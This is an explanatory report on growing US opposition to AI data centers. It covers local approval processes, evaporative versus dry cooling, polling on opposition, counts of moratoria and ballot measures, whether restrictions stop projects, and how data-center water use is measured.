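# Public opposition to AI data centers: local grievances, water and drought claims, and why the objections survive rebuttal

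## What an AI data center is and how one gets approved

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store, process and transmit digital information for services such as streaming video, card payments, web searches and chatbots. In 2025 and 2026, technology companies set out to build many more and much larger data centers in the United States, largely to train and run artificial intelligence. Many of the communities they chose opposed the projects. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* (Shah, 2026) cites a count of more than 300 cities, towns and counties that had banned or paused new sites by July 2026. Much of the dispute is about how these buildings get rid of heat and who has the power to approve them.

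### Types and sizes

Data centers range from a server room in an office building to a campus the size of a small town. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the water research group Pacific Institute, sorts them mainly by owner and purpose. Enterprise data centers serve the one organization that owns them. Colocation data centers lease space to tenants, who bring their own computers. Hyperscale data centers belong to the largest technology companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first hyperscale data center opened in Oregon in 2006. Hyperscale sites grew from about 20% of data center capacity in 2018 to 48% in 2025.

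"Hyperscale" has no standard definition, and people use it to describe either the size of the building or the kind of company behind it. Cooley and Shimabuku set the threshold at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, which is low, since a typical supermarket has several times that floor area. Great Plains Institute (2026), in a playbook for local governments, sets the threshold by electricity instead, at 100 megawatts, and notes that companies build such sites in phases until several facilities form one campus. In ordinary use, the word means a very large data center run by or for a major technology company. This includes some colocation sites, since a colocation firm may lease a whole building to a single tenant.

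Electricity is the better measure for a town, because the grid connection and the heat both grow with it. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of use equal to one million watts. A 100 MW site at full load all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?* The site would therefore use as much as about 81,000 average American homes, or about 59,000 in Louisiana, where homes buy the most. Real sites don't run at full load all year, so these figures are upper limits. A 100 MW site is no longer especially large. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers through Cooling, Energy Storage* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) describes new sites of tens to hundreds of megawatts, with some approaching a gigawatt (1,000 MW).

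### Cooling: saving water or saving electricity

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and it shuts down if that heat isn't removed. A 2022 heat wave in Britain forced Google and Oracle to switch off cloud facilities (Wittenberg and Skibell 2026, *AI's no-win choice*).

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides cooling into two stages. Air or liquid first carries heat from the servers to a heat exchanger inside the facility. AI chips run so hot that operators often pipe liquid directly to them, in a closed loop that reuses the same fluid and consumes almost no water. The heat then has to leave the building. Evaporative cooling carries it off in water vapor, while dry cooling works like a car radiator, with fans pushing outside air past the hot fluid. On very hot days the air alone may not be cool enough, so the fans work harder and refrigeration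 equipment may have to help. Many newer sites combine the two methods, using outside air for most of the year and adding water in hot weather.

When a developer calls a data center's cooling "closed loop," that therefore does not settle how much water it will use, because the phrase describes only the first stage. Han and colleagues mention a site with a recirculating loop whose owner has still reserved a large municipal supply for the hottest days. Ben Townsend, who heads infrastructure and sustainability at Google, told Wittenberg and Skibell that the question to ask is how the cooling plant gets rid of its heat.

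Evaporative cooling saves a lot of electricity when the grid has the least spare capacity. Amazon says that a planned campus in Louisiana will use outside air for 87% of the year, and that evaporative cooling on the remaining days will cut its electricity demand by 25 to 35%. Ren and colleagues cite another company's figures for power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. In a Central European climate, evaporative cooling lowered the peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10. For a site with 100 MW of computers, that cuts peak demand from 135 MW to 110 MW, and the 25 MW saved equals the average draw of about 20,000 American homes. Google calculates that in Central Europe, using 264 million gallons of water saves 41,000 megawatt-hours, which is a bit over six gallons for each kilowatt-hour saved.

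Most of these numbers come from companies that want water allocations, and there is evidence on the other side. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) compares operating data centers across several climates and finds that design and day-to-day operation matter more than the type of cooling. Some dry systems matched or beat evaporative ones. Those findings may still be compatible with a summer penalty. Ren and colleagues show simulations of a very efficient site in Virginia and in Texas without water assistance. Its annual PUE stays below 1.05, which is excellent, but its hourly PUE often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours, and high readings last 5 to 12 hours a day over several months.

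A data center that promises to use "no water" for cooling uses more electricity. The increase can be small over a year but much larger in a heat wave, when air conditioners across the region are also running. Some of the extra electricity may also come from power plants that use water. Microsoft and the developer Quality Technology Services have made this promise and accept the higher power use. Google and Amazon evaporate water for cooling in wetter places and say they avoid doing so in drought-prone ones. Which choice is worse for the neighbors depends on whether the area is shorter of water or of power in summer.

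### Where the sites are going

Developers look for available and cheap electricity, favorable taxes and regulation, fast internet connections and land. Cooley and Shimabuku infer from the number of sites in dry areas that water has not been a major factor in choosing them. Developers have recently turned to rural areas. In an industry database from February 2026, 87% of operating data centers were in urban areas and 67% of planned ones were in rural areas, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*. Counties with no data centers had 39% of the planned ones. Three-quarters of planned data centers are in the South and Midwest, and Georgia had 141 planned and 94 in operation.

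Pew's "planned" category includes land that a company has merely set aside, and it counts data centers rather than megawatts, so it is a better guide to the direction of development than to how much will get built. Pew estimates that 38% of Americans already live within five miles of a working data center. The change for many rural counties is that their first one may be a hyperscale campus.

Local land use codes often do not mention data centers. Larimer County, Colorado, had no definition of a data center in its code when it paused applications in January 2026, according to the county's *Data Center Regulations*. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reviewed 23 local zoning ordinances on data centers for *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) and found that nine defined the term in the local code for the first time.

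### From site selection to construction

The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for lawmakers, is subtitled "No single agency approves a data center." The same is true well beyond Utah. A project goes through a series of separate decisions, and the early ones are private.

A data center project tends to begin with a broker or developer looking for land near a strong power supply. The newsletter writer peterjwicks describes brokers who check a site's land and power, take an option on the parcel (a paid right to buy it later on agreed terms), and then offer it to data center companies. Only the landowner has to consent to the option, and may not know who the eventual customer is. Quartz (2026) reported that two companies registered in Delaware acted as fronts for projects in Arkansas that turned out to be Google's.

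The electric utility then studies whether the grid can carry the load and what connecting it would require. In Maryland, the regional grid operator, PJM, takes part in the study, and the developer makes financial commitments to the utility in a master power agreement, according to Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). A state utility commission may also have to review the contract. Developers often secure power before zoning approval, and a site with power is valuable in itself. One developer told Levy (2026), in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, that firms worried about a zoning fight are considering selling such sites instead of trying to build on them.

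Tax terms can take shape at about the same time. A city or county may grant an abatement, which typically freezes a property's taxable value for a number of years. State legislatures write broader exemptions, such as the one Kansas passed in 2025, which exempts data centers costing more than $250 million from sales tax for 20 years. The local government that negotiates the terms can also change. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed the land for a Google project and then worked out the tax agreements, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Osage County commissioners had balked at Google's offer of a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and the company cut the county out of the tax deal.

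The project then goes to the zoning authorities. Every zone has a list of permitted uses. If data centers are on the list "by right," planning staff only check that the plans fit the code, with no vote and usually no hearing. Otherwise the developer must ask for a rezoning or a special-use permit, and officials hold a public hearing and can refuse. Localities choose between these systems and sometimes switch. Fairfax County, Virginia, allows data centers by right in certain industrial and commercial zones, subject to buffers and size thresholds, while Harrisonburg, also in Virginia, now requires a special-use permit, according to the National League of Cities (2025).

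Where a data center needs a vote of approval, local officials can block it. In Matthews, North Carolina, the mayor told developers that the vote would be unanimous against them, and they withdrew a project that would have funded half the city's budget. But in Coweta County, Georgia, the board voted three to two to approve a 4.9-million-square-foot data center over the objections of a residents' group that now has more than 8,000 members on Facebook.

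Residents usually first hear of a project around this point, from a hearing notice or the local paper. By then, arrangements for land, power and sometimes taxes are well advanced. The founder of the Coweta County group learned from an article that the site would run behind her house. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials had known about a proposed campus for a year before residents did, and documents showing its full extent came out days before a rezoning vote in October 2025. Minnesota Reformer found that officials elsewhere in the state had also known about projects before residents did, often under nondisclosure agreements. Projects can stay hidden without such agreements, too. An older article in the trade magazine Mission Critical told developers that they could have land rezoned without stating publicly that they planned a data center.

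Reporters tend to cover disputes, so these cases probably lean toward the worst-handled projects. But the order of events matters even when nobody hides anything. In *A Question of Fit*, a Caltech policy center report, Kassir (2026) argues that a community's leverage drops sharply once a project has its approvals and the utility has committed to serve it. After that, the developer has little reason to accept new conditions.

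Environmental and building permits come afterward or at the same time. The public has a say in only some of these, as the Utah process shows.

| Decision in Utah | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City or county government | Speak at a planning commission hearing |
| Project that fits existing zoning | City or county, under its existing rules | Generally no hearing |
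| Certain large electricity contracts | Public Service Commission | Follow the public docket; the state's large-load law requires no notice or comment period for the specific project |
| Air permit, for example for backup generators | Division of Air Quality | Comment for at least 30 days and request a hearing |
| New or changed water rights | State Engineer | File a protest within 20 days |
| Building and fire permits | Local officials | Generally no formal comment |

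A data center that buys water from an existing supplier does not normally need the State Engineer's review, so there is no protest period.

Approval times vary widely. Rodgers Consulting allows 12 to 24 months for a rezoning in Maryland, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 each for the site plan and the engineering plans, and one or two for the building permit. Done one after another, these stages and the grading permit take between three and five and a half years. Mission Critical mentioned places where a rezoning took as little as three months. Construction then goes in phases, so a campus may still be growing years after the vote.

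### What a moratorium pauses

Many local governments respond to a proposal their code doesn't cover by adopting a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on applications or permits. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* sets out the usual requirements. Officials must show that they need time to study the effects or write new rules, and they must set an end date, often no more than a year away. Ypsilanti, Michigan, paused permits for 60 days, and Harvey County, Kansas, paused them until the end of 2028. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes the first statewide moratorium, New York's one-year halt on discretionary environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW.

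A moratorium generally doesn't affect data centers that are already running, and it usually exempts those already approved. The one in Frederick County, Maryland, exempts projects under construction and those with earlier development approvals, MeriTalk reported. Applications still under review are often exempt too. Lawyers advise local governments to exempt them because a developer who has obtained a permit or spent heavily under the old rules may have a "vested right" to proceed. One company is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, on that ground, saying it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW site after the county confirmed that the zoning allowed it by right. Officials in Stafford County, Virginia, concluded that they could not lawfully halt 11 applications already under review, according to Potomac Local.

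One exception is DeKalb County, Georgia, which stopped granting and denying applications as well as accepting them. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, analyzed 348 moratorium texts, on solar, wind and battery projects as well as data centers, and found that 77% list no exemptions. Even these may not stop every pending project, because state law may still protect the developer. Bommarito also counts two states, Virginia and Pennsylvania, where localities are not allowed to impose moratoria. Front Royal and Warren County, in Virginia, adopted one anyway in June 2026, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). In Loudoun County, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the country, the county attorney warned that a pause probably could not stop applications that staff approve administratively.

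A moratorium may therefore not stop the project that provoked it. Lawyers at WilmerHale advise developers to worry less about the pause than about the setbacks, noise limits and water conditions that officials write during it, since those rules will apply to later projects.

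## How much opposition there is, and how it is measured

"Opposition" in news reports can mean an answer to a pollster, a protest, a local restriction or a stopped project. Answering a poll takes seconds, while a campaign takes months. A restriction needs a council majority, and a stopped project means that a company has given up a site. A moratorium may spare the project that provoked it, so a count of moratoria is not a count of defeated projects. All four kinds of opposition have grown since 2025, but the evidence is good for the polls and poor for the stopped projects.

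### How opinion moved

The best evidence that opposition has changed comes from pollsters who asked the same question more than once. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers three national surveys of registered voters. The firm asked voters whether they supported building data centers across the country, in their local area, and on property near their homes.

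| Where the data centers would go | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% for, 14% against | 45% for, 42% against | 36% for, 53% against |
| Local area | 51% for, 26% against | 36% for, 52% against | 25–26% for, 65% against |
| Near the voter's home | 37% for, 40% against | 23% for, 64% against | 17–18% for, 73–74% against |

In early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers coming to their communities, so the 65% support was probably weakly held. Most of the 39-point rise in opposition has to have come from the kind of voter who would have said yes a year earlier. The share taking no side on the national question fell only about 10 points, from about 21% in March 2025 to about 11% in April 2026.

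Heatmap Pro, a data service run by the news site Heatmap, asked registered voters four times in a year whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition reached 51% in February 2026, 71% in May and 75% in August. In the August 2026 poll, more than six in ten were strongly opposed and 4% strongly in favor. The rise has slowed since May, and opposition may be near a ceiling. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that November exit polls for NBC and CBS both put opposition to a data center in the voter's own community at 76%.

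Both series rely on people who answer surveys online, who could be unusual in some way. A Washington Post and Schar School poll in Virginia provides a check, because it drew a random sample from the voter rolls and reached most people by live phone call. The share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in March 2026 (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*). Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so these voters were not reacting to something new.

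The shift crosses party lines, though unevenly. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and by 75 points among Democrats. In *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, Teirstein and Yoder cite other survey data in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate ones. That is unusual, since on most environmental questions moderate Republicans are closer to Democrats.

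### What the wording does

A single poll is a much weaker guide than a trend, and two from the spring of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In March, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed an AI data center in their area, and 27% were in favor. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) gives the full question. In May, the communications firm Milltown Partners found that 38% supported a data center near their home and 34% opposed one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

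The most obvious possible explanation is the list of answers. Gallup offered four (strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose and strongly oppose), so people with no settled view had to lean one way or volunteer that they had no opinion, which very few did. In the Milltown poll, 28% took neither side. Two other polls also left a large middle group. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Public First, working with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, found 26% in support and 46% opposed. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a Blue Rose Research survey for the environmental advocacy group Climate Power, let people say that they objected only to a data center in their own community. Eight percent chose that answer, in addition to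 the 52% who opposed building near residential areas generally.

The last column of the table leaves out everyone who took no side, which makes the polls easier to compare.

| Poll | What people judged | For | Against | Against, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 | An AI data center in their area | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners, May 2026 | A data center near their home | 38% | 34% | 47% |
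| Public First, August 2026 | A new data center in their community | 26% | 46% | 64% |
| Blue Rose Research, February 2026 | Data centers near residential areas, including their own | 16% | 60% | 79% |

The missing middle answer therefore explains only part of the gap between Gallup and Milltown. Even if all of Milltown's uncommitted respondents had been opposed, opposition would have been 62%, nine points below Gallup's figure. Heatmap polled registered voters in the same month as Milltown and found 71% opposed. Gallup's mention of AI probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. In April, Change Research asked some voters a question that mentioned AI and others one that described data centers as places that store information and process data. National opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, and at the local level the wording made almost no difference.

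The remaining possible explanation is the sample. Milltown recruited from online panels and interviewed extra voters in five states with projects under way, including Texas and Georgia. It also advises AI labs, though that alone doesn't make its number wrong. Whatever the cause, Milltown's result is the outlier, and quoting it as the state of public opinion would be a mistake.

The other figures still vary a lot, from half to 69%. In October half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). A SurveyMonkey poll for Decision Desk put opposition at 69%, according to TechRadar (2026). Rasmussen Reports put it at 57% in late November (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

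Comparisons within one poll avoid much of this trouble. In the same March survey, Gallup used parallel wording to ask about nuclear power plants, and 53% opposed a local one. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001, but opposition to data centers exceeded that level the first time Gallup asked. Public First asked about ten kinds of development, and a new data center had the least support, behind new housing (58%), a solar farm (47%) and a power plant or other electrical infrastructure (35%). Forty-nine percent said they would rather leave nearby land undeveloped, even if a data center were its only viable use.

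Opposition also depends on how close the data centers are. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centers in the country, 52% in the state and 65% in their own town. A headline that "Americans oppose data centers" may be based on any of these three kinds of question.

### A moratorium, a vote and a price

Support for a moratorium is another separate measure. In the Milltown poll, 49% supported a temporary ban on new construction, 16% opposed one, 27% were neutral and 8% didn't know. Since only 34% opposed a data center near home, at least 15% wanted a pause without objecting to a nearby site. They may want rules or answers about costs first. Counting them among people who want no data centers would misrepresent their views.

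Polls also differ on how much people care. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in how they voted for Congress. Lundry compares this with a TrueDot.ai survey, paid for by OpenAI, in which 3% named data centers as their most important issue. Both sets of answers can be honest, as an experiment by TrueDot shows. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether the issue had influenced them at all, and only those who said yes got the follow-up. In that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some." Many people will report some influence when the question presumes it.

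The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who opposed a local data center, or had no opinion, how much money would buy their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. The question was hypothetical, so the dollar amounts are unreliable, but the spread is more informative because it suggests that a large group would negotiate and a smaller one would not.

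### Do opponents live near data centers?

Only 8% of opponents in the Milltown poll said they knew of a data center near their home. This is weak evidence for Axios's interpretation that most opposition doesn't come from neighbors and that data centers are a proxy for anger about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that 23% of all Americans in the survey thought a data center might be near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. If that is right, opponents are about as likely as anyone else to know of one.

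The 8% also measures awareness of nearby data centers, not distance from them. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center, so most people who have one in the area evidently don't know it. A data center can be an anonymous building in an office park, which is easy to miss.

A Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026 provides better evidence on distance. People who live near an existing or planned data center and those who don't had similar views about the effects on the environment, home energy costs and local jobs, so living near one does not seem to make people more hostile or to reassure them. But most of these data centers are urban, and many are much smaller than the campuses now causing disputes, so the result is weak evidence about the views of people beside a hyperscale site. The survey also came before most of the swing in opinion.

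Opponents who don't live next to a project can still have a stake in it, because a utility may spread grid costs over a whole region. They may also be objecting to a proposed data center, which would not count as a data center near home. A later section covers the reasons they give and whether their objections are really about AI.

### Protest

The main counts of protest come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 396 groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, in every state but one. The next quarter's total was 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). It is odd for a popular movement to double in one quarter and then barely grow,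 particularly while opinion was still hardening, so some of the jump may reflect a more thorough search.

A group count also gives a residents' association of thousands the same weight as a new Facebook page. In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, Miklian (2026) had language models check 100 records from the Data Center Opposition Tracker, a list of groups and their activities, against excerpts from the sources. The excerpts fully supported the named group in seven cases and partly supported it in ten. This is a reason to be cautious about any list of this kind, though an excerpt may leave out a name that appears elsewhere in the source.

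Petitions are a worse measure of local feeling. Data Center Watch counted more than 235,000 signatures in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 on Change.org, where people can sign from anywhere. That total shows that the campaign spread widely online, but it is weak evidence of how many of the project's neighbors object.

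### Restrictions, including many with no project in sight

Researchers can at least check restrictions against a legal text, but totals still differ. One count listed more than 300 bans and pauses by July 2026, while Heatmap Pro counted more than 530 counties and municipalities with a restriction or ban in August. The most detailed analysis is by Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, who assembled an inventory of 2,191 data center projects and matched it to Bommarito's database of moratoria. Miklian finds 603 restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026. Of these, 534 date from 2026, 58 from 2025 and 11 from earlier. Most were still active, and local governments had rescinded six.

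A county counts as restricting data centers if any government inside it has done so, so a township's pause puts the whole county on the list. The 445 listed counties are about 14% of American counties. The database's compilers flagged 234 of the 603 records for checking against the sources, so the total is somewhat provisional.

Miklian's inventory lists no data center project in 256 of the 445 counties, or 57.5%. Another 147 had a project on record by the month they acted. Miklian interprets the 256 as counties preparing, with officials writing rules before any developer arrives. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes the same trend from Alaska to Florida. This seems right for many places, but the inventory draws on public sources, and developers often keep projects private for months. Some of the 256 may have had a project that officials or residents had heard about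 but that was missing from the inventory. A rumor can be enough to start a campaign, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026).

Actual projects still make a large difference. About 27% of counties with a recorded project adopted a restriction, against 10% of those without one. Miklian also followed counties month by month until their first restriction. In an average month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction. The monthly rate was about 18 per thousand higher in the six months starting with a project's announcement, and around four or five per thousand higher after that.

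Restrictions may also spread through contacts between opponents. Miklian describes a "snowball effect" among counties where the same group is active, but the test is inconclusive because the estimate for neighboring counties rests on five adoptions and its margin of error includes no effect. Counties where local news had covered a project by the month of its announcement later adopted restrictions at nearly the same rate as counties without such coverage, 11 of 82 compared with 10 of 82. This early coverage was more common in counties with at least three news outlets (60%) than in counties with fewer (40%).

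State governments have done far less than towns. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. By July, according to S&P Global (2026), New York had imposed its one-year permit pause and lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays, six of which had failed. Maine's governor had vetoed another, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted one project that had strong local support.

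### The November 2026 ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 jurisdictions across eight states decided 42 local questions about data centers, by Miklian's count, and the side favoring restrictions won all of them. Its share of the vote ran from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. Voters rejected all 13 questions that asked them to permit or endorse development and approved all 29 that proposed bans, pauses or conditions. Ten of the 42 questions were only advisory. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential vote, 29 had voted Republican.

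Other counts differ. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's figure of 41 measures in ten states. Lundry counts 47 in ten states, 46 of which went to the restrictive side. In the one exception, about 75% of 430 voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a measure that would have required an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects. The counts seem to differ mainly because Lundry includes measures that affect data centers without naming them, while Miklian counts only questions specifically about data centers.

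Lundry's breakdown shows that wording also matters in ballot measures. The restrictive side averaged 81% on advisory questions that simply asked whether people wanted data centers, 79% on specific projects, and 51% on review procedures that didn't mention data centers.

These results are real votes with huge margins, but they don't measure national opinion, since they come from places where residents or officials cared enough to get a question onto the ballot, 21 of them in Ohio. About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures. A lost vote isn't always what stops a project. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters voted to overturn four rezonings, but the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

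### Whether restrictions stop projects

Miklian also asked whether developers build less where local governments act early, using 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a government in the county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, counting the announcement month as the first. By October 2026, construction had started on 18 of the 110 (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

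Most of the 31-point gap comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so these had ten months at most to break ground, while many of the others had had years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size in megawatts, the gap shrank to 7.9 points.

Even that number is uncertain because so few projects were under early restrictions. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data, runs from 16.75 points fewer construction starts to 1.99 points more. The data are therefore consistent with early restrictions having no effect or a substantial one.

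A narrower interval would not settle the matter, because several features of the data would remain:

- Some projects died before anyone restricted them. Developers cancelled 24 of the 110. The restriction came first in eight cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both fell in the same month in six.
- The match is by county, and a city's pause has no force outside the city. Many restrictions also exempt the project in question. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the company Nebius that was already under review, yet it counts among the 110. Without it the estimated gap is 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.
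- A project with financing trouble or no grid connection may fail whatever the council does. Such a project may also be slower to start, which gives a council more time to act.
- Of the 18 projects that started, 15 have no recorded start month, so the order of events is mostly unknown.

Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had already mobilized, but found the reverse. Developers had started 17 of the 71 projects where the records show opposition before the first restriction, compared with one of the 39 where they show none. The adjusted gap is 18.8 percentage points (interval 6.7 to 31.1).

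Protest almost certainly does not help developers. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to fight, and also puts the project beyond the reach of a moratorium on new applications. In Birmingham, Alabama, the council paused applications for large data centers for 180 days while two projects already in permitting went ahead. If Miklian is right, residents organize against projects that are far enough along to get built, and the 39 were mostly at an earlier stage. The records could also miss opposition in places with little press coverage.

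Some claims in Miklian's paper go beyond its data. It says early restrictions are the most likely to halt construction, which the regression doesn't establish. It also says opponents have stopped or moved hundreds of projects, but the dated sample contains 95 cancellations for any reason. Its evidence is stronger on when and where local governments act.

### "$130 billion blocked or delayed"

The best-known measure of the opposition's success is Data Center Watch's estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web put "blocked $130 billion" in its headline, but the public summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and the project-level data are for sale.

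Data Center Watch's first report did separate blocked projects from delayed ones. Of $64 billion over two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion, or 28%, and delayed the other $46 billion. At the same ratio, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would have been blocked. The ratio could easily have changed, so this is only an illustration, but it is a more reasonable first guess at the amount blocked than the headline figure.

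Other trackers count fewer cancellations. Heatmap Pro found at least 25 projects that developers cancelled over local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Data Center Watch counted at least 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025, so if the two trackers covered similar projects, about half were cancellations. The research firm Sightline Climate listed only nine cancelled projects in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which reported that most of the projects in trouble faced delays.

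Sightline expected 30 to 50% of the data centers due in 2026 to be late, and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes of delay alongside community opposition. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis dispute Sightline's figures. They argue that the flagged projects are mostly early-stage proposals, often from inexperienced developers, and that the largest companies' construction is well ahead of what the totals imply. The same objection applies to Data Center Watch's dollar figures, since a project's announced value is what the developer hoped to spend.

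The total also varies widely from quarter to quarter. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* put the total for 2025 at $156 billion or more, and its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) reported $98 billion for the second quarter alone. The total fell from $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $68 billion in the second, while polls were still getting worse for the industry. A few very large proposals can move it by tens of billions of dollars. Adding quarters together risks counting a project twice, once when it is delayed and again when it is cancelled.

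Outright cancellations seem to be rising. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that they doubled in the third quarter of 2026, halting an estimated $64 billion in planned investment. Some long delays end in cancellation. Near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia, opponents fought a 2,100-acre plan for years, the county stopped defending its rezoning in court, and in July 2026 the developer Quality Technology Services abandoned the project. A cancellation may only move a data center to another town, and none of these totals show where the developers went next.

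### Outside the United States

Organized opposition exists in other countries, but it does not seem to have become majority opinion there as it has in the United States. In 2026, Data Center Watch began tracking campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa, which raise many of the same complaints about power, water and approvals. In Luxembourg, a Google proposal stayed suspended for years and became an issue in local politics, according to research that Miklian cites. Denmark has paused new grid connections for data centers, though such a pause can reflect a shortage of grid capacity as much as public hostility. Public First's *The opposition to data centers*, a slide deck from August 2026, calls the strength of American opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" and attributes much of the difference to Democratic voters. American opinion was evenly split a year earlier,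 so the gap may not last.

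## How much water data centers use

Water use is one of the main objections to data centers, and the figures people hear are hard to reconcile. Residents read that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write an email, and that a planned campus could need 8 million gallons on a hot day. Developers reply that most data centers use no more water than an office building. Some of these claims are wrong, but others are compatible because they measure different things.

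### One building, several answers

"Water use" can mean withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, including water later returned. Consumption is the part that isn't returned, mostly because it evaporates. A data center with evaporative cooling withdraws more than it consumes because evaporation leaves minerals behind, and operators have to flush some of the remaining water into the sewer to keep the minerals from building up.

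The industry's standard measure of water efficiency is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. The peaking factor, a site's highest daily water use divided by its average daily use, measures how uneven that use is. Indirect water use happens off site, mainly at the power plants that supply the site and in the factories that make its equipment.

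American data centers consumed a modeled average of 0.36 liters of water per kilowatt-hour used by their computers in 2023, according to Cooley and Shimabuku. At that rate, a data center whose computers draw 100 MW all year, or 876 million kilowatt-hours, consumes 315 million liters a year (83 million gallons), or about 228,000 gallons a day. EPRI (2025), the electric power industry's research institute, did the same calculation for a 150 MW site and got 340,000 gallons a day.

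A typical large data center consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, so the site would take about 308,000 gallons a day from its supplier. If demand on its hottest day were six times the average, it would need about 1.85 million gallons that day.

The power plants that supply data centers also consume water. Guidi and Dominici (2026) mapped 472 large sites in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, and their totals work out to about 1.95 liters consumed at power plants and reservoirs per kilowatt-hour. For a site whose computers draw an average of 100 megawatts, that adds about 500 million gallons a year, assuming the site uses 11% more electricity than its computers do, the average for the large technology companies in Han and colleagues' data.

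| The same 100 MW site | Gallons a year | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption on site | 83 million | 228,000 |
| Withdrawal on site | 113 million | 308,000 |
| Withdrawal on the hottest day | | 1.85 million |
| Consumption on site and for its electricity | 584 million | 1.6 million |

A developer could truthfully say 228,000 gallons a day, and an opponent 1.85 million, about the same building.

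Converting gallons into households creates more room for error. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, puts the average American home's indoor use at 138 gallons a day. Dividing 228,000 by 138 gives about 1,650 homes. But the site's 228,000 gallons evaporate, while most of a home's water goes down the drain to a treatment plant. Han and colleagues estimate that homes consume 5 to 15% of the water they withdraw, so the site consumes as much as very roughly 11,000 to 33,000 homes and withdraws as much as about 2,200. The withdrawal comparison is more useful to a water utility, which has to treat and pump everything the site takes, while consumption matters more to people downstream who depend on the same river.

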